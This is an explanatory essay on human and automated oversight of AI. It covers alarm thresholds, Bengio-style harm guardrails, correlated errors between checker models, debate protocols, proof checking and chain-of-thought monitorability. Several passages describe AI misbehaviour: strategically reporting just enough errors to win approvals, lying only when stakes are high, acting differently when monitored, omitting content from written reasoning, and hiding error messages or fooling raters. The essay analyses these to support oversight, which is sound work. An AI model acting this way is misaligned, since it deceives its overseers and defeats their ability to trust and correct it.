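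Without the AI, the overseer would stop everything, because a 1% chance of an error is already above her threshold for stopping. Flags therefore don't change what she does. The AI can save her money only when it doesn't flag something, and a missing flag becomes reliable enough to act on when the AI catches one more error in a hundred.

The answer depends on how rare errors are. The AI flags 90% of faulty changes and 5% of sound ones, so a flag multiplies the odds of an error by 18. It stays silent on 10% of faulty changes and 95% of sound ones, so silence divides the odds by 9.5. As errors become rarer, the chance of an error falls after both a flag and silence, as the table below shows, so flags are right less often and silence is safer. Once the error rate is 1% or lower, each further tenfold drop cuts both chances roughly tenfold.

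| Changes with a serious error | Flagged changes with an error | Unflagged changes with an error | What she should stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 67% | 1.2% | Everything |
| 1% | 15% | 0.11% | Everything, but only just |
| 0.1% | 1.8% | 0.011% | Flagged changes |
| 0.01% | 0.18% | 0.0011% | Flagged changes |
| 0.001% | 0.018% | 0.00011% | Nothing |

With these costs, whether the AI flags a change should affect her decision only if between about 1 in 18,000 and 1 in 106 changes have a serious error. Within that range, she should stop a flagged change even when more than 99% of flags are false.

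The overseer also has more trouble learning how reliable a missing flag is. When the AI flags a change, the engineers examine it and she learns whether the flag was right. But to show that at most 0.1% of unflagged changes have an error, she would need to check about 3,000 of them and find no errors, and the AI has given her no reason to check any of them.

### Responding to alarms and relying on silence

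With such a low threshold, it makes sense to set the AI to flag more changes. If a more sensitive setting caught 99% of errors but flagged 30% of sound changes, the total cost would fall from $10.5 million to about $4 million. Designers of safety alarms often reason this way. *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* calls this the fail-safe approach and describes its main drawback, the "cry wolf" effect, in which people who hear many false alarms respond more slowly or stop responding.

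At the more sensitive setting, only about 3% of flags are right. If the overseer grew tired of them and ignored more than about 7% of the flags at random, she would lose more money than by acting on every flag at the original setting.

Meyer, Wiczorek and Günzler, in *Measures of reliance and compliance in aided visual scanning*, distinguish two ways in which people use an alarm. Compliance is the tendency to act when there is an alarm, and reliance is the tendency not to act while there is none. (This is a narrower meaning of "reliance" than in the earlier sections.)

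Ideally, false alarms would affect only how people respond to alarms, and misses would affect only how much they rely on the absence of an alarm. In the first example, doubling the false alarms would cut the share of flags that are right from 15% to 8%, but would barely affect the share of unflagged changes that contain an error. Doubling the misses would double the errors among unflagged changes, but would lower the share of flags that are right only to 14%.

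Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, tested whether people behave like this. They had 32 students use a joystick to track a moving target while watching a hard-to-read gauge. In half of the 80 trials, the gauge left its safe range and the students had to press a key. One group had no alarm, and the other three had alarms of different quality. The researchers told students in advance which kind of mistake their alarm would make.

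| Alarm | Correct alarms | False alarms | Misses | Average response time when the alarm was right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | – | 0.91 seconds |
| Perfect | 40 | 0 | 0 | 0.41 seconds |
| Prone to false alarms | 40 | 32 | 0 | 1.69 seconds |
| Prone to misses | 8 | 0 | 32 | 0.37 seconds |

(For the group without an alarm, the time is for the corresponding trials.)

Students whose alarm often missed failures behaved sensibly. They responded to the alarm as fast as students with a perfect one, and they watched the gauge when the alarm was silent. Watching the gauge made their tracking worse, but they noticed 95% of the failures the alarm missed.

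False alarms hurt performance more. Students who heard many of them took longer to respond to a real failure than students with no alarm, and were worse at telling failures from normal readings. Their alarm never missed a failure, so they could have ignored the gauge while it was silent, but they still tracked the target less accurately during those periods than the perfect-alarm group.

Dixon and colleagues suggest that false alarms are easier to notice than misses, so people may conclude that the whole system is unreliable. The students may instead have checked the gauge early because they expected an alarm, which would have been reasonable when 72 of the 80 trials had one. The researchers doubt this because these students were slower to respond, not faster.

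The groups had only about eight students each, and failures were far more common than serious errors are likely to be in an AI's work. Other experiments have had mixed results. In some, misses also made people less responsive to alarms. *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?* found that drivers in a simulated task ignored warnings whether or not they were fairly reliable, and cites other driving studies in which people followed warnings about equally often despite different rates of false alarms. The evidence is enough to show that C should include more than the engineers' wasted time, because a false alarm can also make the overseer less attentive to the next alarm and to her other work. However, there is too little evidence to estimate how much to add to C for this.

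### Blocking actions automatically

A guardrail, a program that automatically blocks dangerous actions, needs a probability of harm for each action, even though it doesn't depend on a person's patience with false alarms. Different theories about the world can give very different probabilities. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) shows how to put an upper limit on the probability of harm without knowing which theory is true.

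Suppose a guardrail blocks actions with more than a 0.1% chance of harm, and is considering three theories.

| Theory | Probability of the theory, given the data | Chance of harm according to the theory |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 0.01% |
| 2 | 9% | 0.02% |
| 3 | 1% | 5% |

The average chance of harm, weighted by the theories' probabilities, is about 0.06%, so a guardrail that used the average would allow the action. But if theory 3 is true, the chance of harm is 5%.

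Bengio and colleagues' guardrail uses the highest estimate from any plausible theory. It ranks the theories from most to least probable, then adds up the probabilities of each theory and those ranked above it. It keeps a theory if its own probability is at least a share α of that total. If α is 5%, the guardrail keeps theories 1 and 2 and allows the action, since their highest estimate is 0.02%. If α is 0.5%, it keeps all three and blocks the action.

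Let w be the prior probability of the true theory. Bengio and colleagues prove that if α is less than δw, then with probability at least 1 − δ the highest estimate is never below the true chance of harm, in any context and at any time. The argument has three steps:

1. Data generated by the true theory can sometimes count against it. But if we divide 1 by the theory's current probability, the result does not rise on average as data come in.
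2. The chance that this result ever grows to more than 1/δ times its starting value is therefore at most δ. So with probability at least 1 − δ, the true theory's probability never falls below δw.
3. Since δw is greater than α, and the theories' probabilities add up to at most 1, the guardrail always keeps the true theory. The highest estimate is then at least as high as the true theory's.

This guarantee can require extreme caution. If the true theory had a prior probability of one in a million and we wanted 99% assurance, α would have to be below one in 100 million. A theory that was almost certainly false could then block an action. If the observations are independent and all come from the same distribution, a less cautious method works after enough data, but the theorem does not specify how much.

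The cost formula from the start of this section uses the average because it minimizes expected cost if the probabilities are right. The cautious guardrail is for someone who wants assurance about the true risk and is willing to stop harmless actions more often to get it.

In a simulation, Bengio and colleagues had an agent repeatedly choose among ten options with uncertain rewards. A reward above a certain level caused an explosion that ended the episode. With α close to 0, the guardrail blocked almost everything, so explosions were rare but the agent earned little reward. With α close to 1, it blocked few actions and explosions were common. At values in between, it did about as well as a guardrail that used the average, sometimes better and sometimes worse. In this test, extra caution clearly reduced the agent's reward, and its benefit depended heavily on choosing α well.

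Limiting the risk of each action also doesn't limit the total risk. As Bengio and colleagues point out, 25 actions that each have a 10% chance of causing an explosion have a 93% chance of causing at least one. At 0.1% per action, a thousand actions have a 63% chance of causing harm. An overseer might tolerate this if it could accept an occasional $1,000,000 loss, but not if a single failure would be irreversible.

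### What the guarantee assumes

The proof requires the true theory to be among the guardrail's candidate theories, with a prior probability above zero. It also assumes that these theories can be put in a list, that harm is a clearly defined yes-or-no event, and that the guardrail can calculate the probabilities correctly. Bengio and colleagues list several of these requirements as open problems, and ask how to prevent an agent from finding loopholes in the risk estimate.

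*A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary*, a commentary on the paper, argues that the first assumption is nearly as hard to check as safety itself, because we would have to know that some theory in the list describes the world accurately enough to predict harm. This seems right for an AI that works on open-ended tasks. With independent data, the probabilities would still concentrate on the theories that best matched the observations, but those theories could be wrong about rare disasters.

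Even a perfectly informed guardrail would make some mistakes. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) proves that, for any non-trivial kind of dangerous behaviour, no algorithm can block every program that has it without also blocking some that don't. The theorem covers all possible programs and doesn't show how common the mistakes would be in practice, so a guardrail could still be very useful. But its designers have to choose between misses and false alarms, and that choice again depends on how much harm each would do.

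### Later versions of the guardrail

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposes using a "Scientist AI", a system that predicts without pursuing goals, as a guardrail that estimates the chance that another AI's action will cause harm. The guardrail would also reject questions whose premise has a probability close to zero, to avoid undefined conditional probabilities.

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) changes the guardrail so that it compares the odds of harm if the system releases an answer with the odds if it withholds the answer. The guardrail withholds the answer if releasing it would raise the logarithm of the odds by more than a set limit.

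This can lead to different decisions from the cost formula. Suppose the limit is a doubling of the odds. The guardrail would withhold an answer that raised the chance of harm from 0.0001% to 0.001%, but release one that raised it from 10% to 11%. If the harm would lose $1,000,000, the first answer adds $9 to the expected loss and the second adds $10,000. (The paper treats all chances below a chosen minimum as equal, so a high enough minimum would let the first answer through.)

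The new guardrail also treats withholding an answer as the safe choice. That is reasonable for instructions that could help someone build a weapon, but not for a warning that a patient needs urgent treatment. The paper acknowledges that such cases need separate analysis. It sets one limit for each answer and another for the whole deployment, but assumes without proof that an honest predictor that stays within the first will also stay within the second.

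Its main theorem addresses a different danger, that training might produce a predictor that systematically hides harm. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), a statement from the nonprofit that released the paper, says the argument does not cover one-off honest mistakes or deliberate misuse. An honest predictor that had never seen evidence of a hazard could therefore still give a much too confident all-clear.

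### What the EU AI Act asks of overseers

Article 14 of the EU AI Act covers human oversight of high-risk AI systems, such as those used in recruitment, credit decisions and law enforcement. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the provider of such a system must enable overseers to remain aware of automation bias, which the law describes as a possible tendency to rely or over-rely automatically on a system's output. Overseers must also be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, interpret its output correctly, override that output, and stop the system safely. These duties apply "as appropriate and proportionate".

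The article sets no threshold for acting on a flag and no limit on how often an unflagged output may be wrong. It also mentions only over-reliance, although the clinicians in Kenya more often erred by ignoring good advice.

In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) criticize the law for placing the duty to enable awareness of automation bias on providers, when the bias also depends on how the organization using the system arranges the work. That organization must assign competent overseers, but the awareness duty does not apply to it. They also expect the duty to be hard to enforce, because proving that an overseer relied too much on an AI often requires knowing what the right decision would have been. They suggest that the technical standards for applying the law refer to current research on how people use AI.

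Awareness may not be enough, since crowd workers in the Google DeepMind study followed many of the AI's wrong verdicts despite repeated warnings.

As of December 2026, Article 14 does not yet apply. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the rules for high-risk systems, citing delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national oversight. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for systems in listed areas such as recruitment and credit, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices and lifts. A system already on the market by the relevant date will generally have to comply only if its design changes significantly afterwards.

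## What if the predictor shares the errors it checks for, or gains by misleading?

In the previous section, a second AI checked the changes a first AI wrote for a bank's payment software. It caught 90% of the changes with serious errors, which was almost enough for the overseer to let unflagged changes through. But suppose its developers had measured that 90% on human programmers' mistakes. If both AIs learned from similar data, the second may overlook the mistakes the first tends to make. If it catches only 40% of them, 0.63% of the unflagged changes will have an error, about six times the risk the overseer can accept.

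A checker may also notice an error and have a reason not to report it. A good track record gives little protection against this or against shared errors, so the overseer needs something to check besides the prediction.

### Two checkers that miss the same faults

Suppose two checkers each miss 1% of faults. If their misses are independent, both miss the same fault 0.01% of the time, so 100 faults in a million get through. If they miss exactly the same faults, 10,000 in a million get through, and the second checker adds nothing. In between, if ρ is the correlation between their misses, the share that both miss is

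0.01² + ρ × 0.01 × 0.99

A correlation of only 0.1 raises this share to 0.11%, which is still much lower than with one checker but eleven times as high as with two independent ones.

Adding more checkers may not help. If each checker misses 1% of faults, and half of those are of a kind that no current model recognizes, 0.5% of faults will get through however many models the overseer uses.

### How alike are different models' mistakes?

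Counting how often two models agree is a poor way to measure whether they share errors, because accurate models agree on most questions anyway. Two models that are each right 90% of the time, with independent errors, will be both right or both wrong on 82% of questions. A better measure is how far the models exceed that 82%, as a fraction of the remaining 18%. If they were both right or both wrong on 91% of questions, they would score one half.

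In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) refined this measure to treat two different wrong answers as a disagreement and to take the models' probabilities into account. They sorted 130 openly available models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. The more accurate the models were, the more similar their mistakes were.

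*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) used a simpler measure, which is how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both get a multiple-choice question wrong. Among 71 models on one leaderboard, the average was 60%, compared with 33% if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. Among 349 models on another, it was 42%, compared with 13%. Models from the same developer shared more mistakes, and so did accurate models, even when they came from different developers.

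Some of this agreement may come from faulty answer keys. If the key is wrong, accurate models will agree on the right answer and all be marked wrong, which would make the best models look especially alike. Tempting wrong options also attract both people and models, but why two checkers make the same mistake makes no difference to an overseer.

Polling many models doesn't solve the problem of shared errors. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5% of the time. If 15 models erred independently and each was right only 80% of the time, their majority vote would be right more than 99% of the time. But at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, so an overseer could still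 use disagreement among models to find questions to check.

Copies of one model are worth even less. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) had ten copies of a model forecast together and found an average correlation of about 0.68 between their errors. The number of independent forecasters that n equally correlated ones are worth is

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

which gives about 1.4 for the ten copies. Even a million copies would be worth less than 1.5. In the section on combining reports, there was no general way to decide how much weight several runs of one system deserve. As a rough guide, this result suggests that if ten copies each report 90% and the prior is even, the listener should be about 96% sure.

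Forecasting studies can exaggerate how far predictors share misconceptions. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes-or-no questions. It measured each error as the forecast minus the outcome. Every forecaster faces the same outcomes, so their errors can correlate even if they share no misconceptions. For example, two forecasters who always said 50% would have perfectly correlated errors.

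Shared mistakes also distort what one AI reports about another, because a judge that would have given the same wrong answer will mark it as right. Goel and colleagues had Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B grade free-text answers without an answer key. It marked 71% of the answers from the smaller Qwen2.5-7B as correct, and 67% of those from Meta's Llama-3.1-70B. But on multiple-choice versions of the questions, Qwen2.5-7B was right 41% of the time and Llama-3.1-70B 51%. All nine judges in the study gave higher scores to models that resembled them, even after the researchers accounted for accuracy.

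These studies mostly used exam questions, so they don't show how often two current models miss the same software bug. The overseer can measure this by planting known faults and counting how many both checkers miss. If each checker misses 10 of 1,000 planted faults and their errors are independent, we would expect about 0.1 shared misses on average. Finding even two would be strong evidence that the errors are not independent. Showing that both checkers miss only 0.01% of faults, the rate expected under independence, would take about 30,000 planted faults without a shared miss.

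### What a report means when the speaker wants something

Economists call messages "cheap talk" when they take no money or effort to send and the listener cannot verify them. In 1982 Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel worked out how much such messages can convey when the speaker and the listener want slightly different things.

Suppose an AI knows how severe an error is on a scale from 0 to 100, with every value equally likely, and reports the severity to a reviewer. She wants to spend as many minutes on the error as its severity, while the AI wants her to spend 10 more. Each loses the square of the difference between the minutes she spends and the minutes they want. If she believed exact figures, the AI would add 10 to each. If she then subtracted 10, it would add 20, and so on, so exact figures cannot remain informative.

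The AI can still credibly tell her whether the severity is above or below 30. She would spend 15 minutes after a low report and 65 after a high one. At a severity of exactly 30, the AI wants her to spend 40 minutes, halfway between the two, so it doesn't care which report it sends. Below 30 it prefers the low report, and above 30 the high one, so it has no reason to lie.

Crawford and Sobel proved that, once neither side can gain by changing its behaviour, the reports always divide the scale into ranges like these. There can be at most seven ranges when the AI wants one extra minute, and at most two when it wants 10. When it wants 25 or more, she learns nothing from its reports. So even if their goals differ only slightly, "99%" could mean no more than "high".

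In 2011 Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow studied a more powerful speaker, who can commit to a policy for what to report. The listener knows the policy and updates correctly, but the speaker can still choose a policy that serves its own interests. A trained AI may be in a similar position if its policy stays the same and the reviewer has learned that policy from the AI's record.

In the first section's example, 2,000 of the 10,000 documents have a serious error. Returning a document takes a day and a missed error leads to ten days of repairs, so the reviewer returns any document with more than a 10% chance of an error. The AI knows which documents are faulty, but gains whenever she approves one. It can report 1,112 of the faulty documents and put the other 888 in one group with the 8,000 sound ones. Just under 10% of this group have an error, so she approves them all.

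| What the AI reports | Documents approved | Errors missed | Days lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 10,000 |
| Every error | 8,000 | 0 | 2,000 |
| Just enough errors to get the rest approved | 8,888 | 888 | 9,992 |

The AI could attach honest probabilities to these reports, 100% for the first group and 10% for the second, and be perfectly calibrated. Yet its reports save her only 8 of the 8,000 days that full reporting would save. A calibration record would not reveal this, because it doesn't include what the AI knew and left out.

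She would do better with a stricter rule. If she could commit to returning any group of documents with more than a 1% chance of an error, the AI could slip in only 80 faulty documents, and she would lose 2,720 days. But she would have to keep to the rule even when a group had a 5% chance of an error and approving it looked worthwhile.

The AI doesn't have to plan any of this. If its training rewards approvals, a policy that reports just enough errors may score best. As with Demski's filtered evidence, the reviewer has to consider how the AI chooses what to tell her, as well as whether what it says is true.

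### A record from cases where lying did not pay

Suppose the overseer is 95% sure that an AI is always honest, and thinks there is a 5% chance that it is honest only when it has nothing to gain by misleading her. She checks its reports on 10,000 routine documents and finds every report correct. Either kind of AI would have produced this record, so the Bayes factor is 1, and she should still give the second possibility a 5% chance.

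Now the AI checks a software change that could give it access to the bank's other systems. One in ten changes of this kind is dangerous. An honest AI, if it makes no mistakes, would clear only the safe ones, while an opportunistic AI would clear them all. After an all-clear, the chance that the change is dangerous is

(0.05 × 0.1) / (0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 1) ≈ 0.55%

This figure is more than five times the threshold in the bank example, and the loss here could be much larger. Another 10,000 routine reports would not lower the figure.

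At low stakes, misbehaviour is more informative than good behaviour. TechRadar quotes Gray Swan's view that a model's cheating on low-stakes tasks "points to larger problems" at higher stakes.

The overseer could learn more from tests in which deception appears to benefit the AI, provided that the AI cannot tell the tests from real cases. That may be hard to arrange. The UK AI Security Institute, a government research organisation, found that models sometimes change their behaviour depending on whether they are being monitored, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report.

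### Having a second AI dispute the answer

The overseer could instead judge a dispute between the AI and a second AI that challenges its answer. Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed this method, called debate, in 2018. She doesn't have to understand the whole answer, because the two AIs narrow their disagreement until she can settle it. For example, one AI claims that a change to the bank's software is sound, and the other replies that one function returns the wrong value. They trace the function step by step and find that they disagree only about which version of a software library the bank uses, which she can look up.

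A dishonest debater can defeat this method by hiding its mistake where nobody can find it. Suppose it claims that a very large number is prime when it is the product of two large primes. It divides the possible factors into ranges and claims that none contains a factor. A quick test shows both debaters that the number is not prime, so they know that at least one range does contain a factor. But finding out which one means factoring the number, which may be impossible in practice. This is the obfuscated arguments problem, and it also came up in experiments with human debaters.

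Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, changed the rules so that the critic doesn't have to find the flaw:

1. The prover gives an answer and breaks the argument for it into subclaims.
2. The estimator gives probabilities for the subclaims.
3. The prover picks a subclaim, says whether its probability is too high, too low or about right, and breaks it down further.
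4. After a fixed number of rounds, a person judges a claim that is small enough to check directly.

The prover gains points if the next estimate, or the person's judgment, differs from the earlier probability in the direction the prover predicted, and loses points if it differs in the opposite direction.

Suppose one of ten subclaims is false and neither AI knows which. The estimator gives each a 90% chance of being true. If the prover picks one and says 90% is too low, it gains 0.1 if the subclaim is true, which happens nine times in ten, and loses 0.9 if it is false, so on average it gains nothing. The estimator can therefore reject the whole argument, and the prover can't expect to gain by objecting.

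Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest prover earns at least a certain minimum reward on average, whatever the estimator does, if it can answer every subclaim and its argument is stable. They also prove that for every prover, some estimator using only moderately more computation limits the prover's average reward according to how often its answers are right. If training finds the best strategy for a prover that must commit to its strategy first, the prover will almost always answer correctly.

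An argument is stable if small doubts about its subclaims add up to only a small doubt about its conclusion. If each subclaim has at most a chance ε of being wrong, the conclusion must have at most a chance ρε of being wrong, for some modest ρ. Suppose two-thirds of the studies of a drug support it. Overturning this majority would take flaws in a quarter of the supporting studies, so ρ is 4. For a proof that needs all of its 100 steps, ρ is 100, because even if each step has only a 1% chance of being wrong, it can be certain that one of them is.

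The guaranteed reward for honesty shrinks quickly as ρ grows. For an argument with three levels of subclaims, it is 1/ρ⁴, which is 1 in 256 for the drug studies and 1 in 100 million for the proof. Training would need a very large number of debates to detect a reward as small as the proof's. The bound on the estimator's computation also grows exponentially with the number of subclaims per round, so each round can have only a few.

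The theorem's proof constructs the estimator using the correct answers, which would take an impractical amount of computation to obtain, so training has to find a good estimator some other way. The guarantee covers average rewards rather than every debate, and assumes the person's final judgments are right. If she shares a misconception with both AIs, the rules will reward them for it.

An honest prover can also lose if the only argument it knows is unstable. The protocol rejects such arguments because it cannot distinguish true ones from false ones. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could prove mathematical subclaims in a form that a computer can check, and debate only the rest. An earlier version of their paper had an error in its main theorem, caused by a faulty definition of stability. Three of the researchers later found and fixed the error.

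### Letting a computer check the proof

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He had found it with the company's AI model Claude. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language for mathematical proofs, which is far too much for anyone to read. The next day, the communities that develop Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, announced that the proof was correct.

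They did not have to trust Claude to reach this conclusion. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that a small program called the kernel checks that each step follows from basic axioms. The kernel would reject an invalid step whether Claude had made a mistake or tried to deceive people, so the proof's validity does not depend on Claude's record, confidence or goals.

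The kernel could have a bug, so the communities also used checkers written in different programming languages, which are unlikely to have the same bug. According to a report by the Slovak news agency TASR, *Experti potvrdili dôkaz Riemannovej hypotézy matematika L. Alpögeho*, dozens of people independently built the same proof file from Alpöge's code. They then ran the checkers on that file, in case the code contained anything malicious. Both precautions, against shared errors and against deception, are much easier to take with a checker than with a language model.

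A checker confirms that a proof establishes a formal statement, but someone still has to make sure that the statement is the right one. *Гипотеза Римана* (2026), a Russian news report, describes how the Lean and Mathlib communities separately confirmed that Alpöge's formal version of the Riemann hypothesis matched the accepted definition. They could do this because mathematicians already agreed on that definition.

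Writing down what one wants can be much harder for software. Suppose an overseer asks for a proof that a program always puts a list of payments in order of date. A program that deletes every payment would pass, since an empty list is in order. She would also have to require that the program keep every payment, which is easy to forget. For many tasks, such as choosing a research project or deciding whether a contract is fair, nobody knows how to write a complete formal statement of success.

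### Reading the AI's reasons

When no proof is possible, the overseer might read the reasoning a model writes before it answers. If the model's stated reason for clearing a change is that the tests passed, she can check whether they did. But a model can reason without writing anything down, and what it writes may leave out reasons that affected its answer.

AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make it possible to monitor AI systems are weakening. In the report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add that some are weakening faster than they expected.

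One of AISI's tests measured how hard a mathematics problem a model could solve without writing out any steps. According to 凤凰网, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for models AISI had tested earlier was about six minutes. If a model can do that much reasoning without writing it out, a short and sensible explanation is weaker evidence that nothing else influenced its answer.

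AISI also told models to leave certain content out of their written reasoning. Recent models did this better than earlier ones but still had difficulty sustaining it over tens of thousands of words. The test shows what models can do when asked, and AISI has no figures for how often they do it in ordinary use.

Researchers can also look inside a model instead of relying on what it writes. In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the AI company Goodfire argued that people can now understand most of the units, or neurons, in large language models. A preliminary check of one model suggested that about 90% of the signals examined had one main function. In *I Can See Everything*, thezvi calls this an important advance but doubts that it will soon let researchers explain models fully. An overseer who knew only what each neuron does would still not know why a model cleared a particular software change.

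### Working out what the evaluator believed

Debate relies on a person's final judgment, and developers train many AI systems on people's ratings. These ratings can reward the wrong behaviour if the person misunderstands what the AI did. In one case, researchers trained a simulated robot hand to grasp a ball. It learned instead to hover between the ball and the camera, because people rating the videos thought it was holding the ball.

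Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, propose interpreting such feedback in light of what the person believed. If she gave a high rating because she thought the hand had grasped the ball, the rating is evidence that she values grasping, and the developers should reward grasping rather than hovering.

In their model, a person judges behaviour by its features, such as "the hand holds the ball". Her rating is

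sum over features of (how strongly she believes the feature is present × how much she values it)

If developers know her beliefs for enough different observations, they can solve for her values and then score the AI on the features that were really present.

This can fail if her beliefs don't vary enough. Suppose a software reviewer always believes that a program works if it passes its tests. If she gives a program that passes 10 points, developers can't tell whether she values working software at 10 and passing tests at 0, or the reverse, so they can't tell how she would rate a program that passes by cheating. They could separate the two values if she also rated a program that she believed worked but that had failed a badly written test. Lang and Forré prove that the ambiguity disappears if her beliefs across all the observations cover, in a precise mathematical sense, every combination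 of features that could occur.

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) gives an example in which an AI installs software and can hide the error messages. A person who sees an empty log has to guess whether the installation went smoothly or the AI hid an error. If she thinks hidden errors are rare, she will rate an empty log highly, and training on her ratings will teach the AI to hide errors. An empty log will then be weaker evidence of a smooth installation than it was when she formed her opinion of it.

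Developers rarely know exactly what an evaluator believes. Lang and Forré show that a less exact model of these beliefs is enough if it can represent every set of values and ratings that the true model allows, and they suggest building it from the internal representations of a large AI model. They have not yet tested this. It would also mean relying on an AI to model the evaluator's beliefs, and an AI with an accurate model of them could predict which errors she would overlook.
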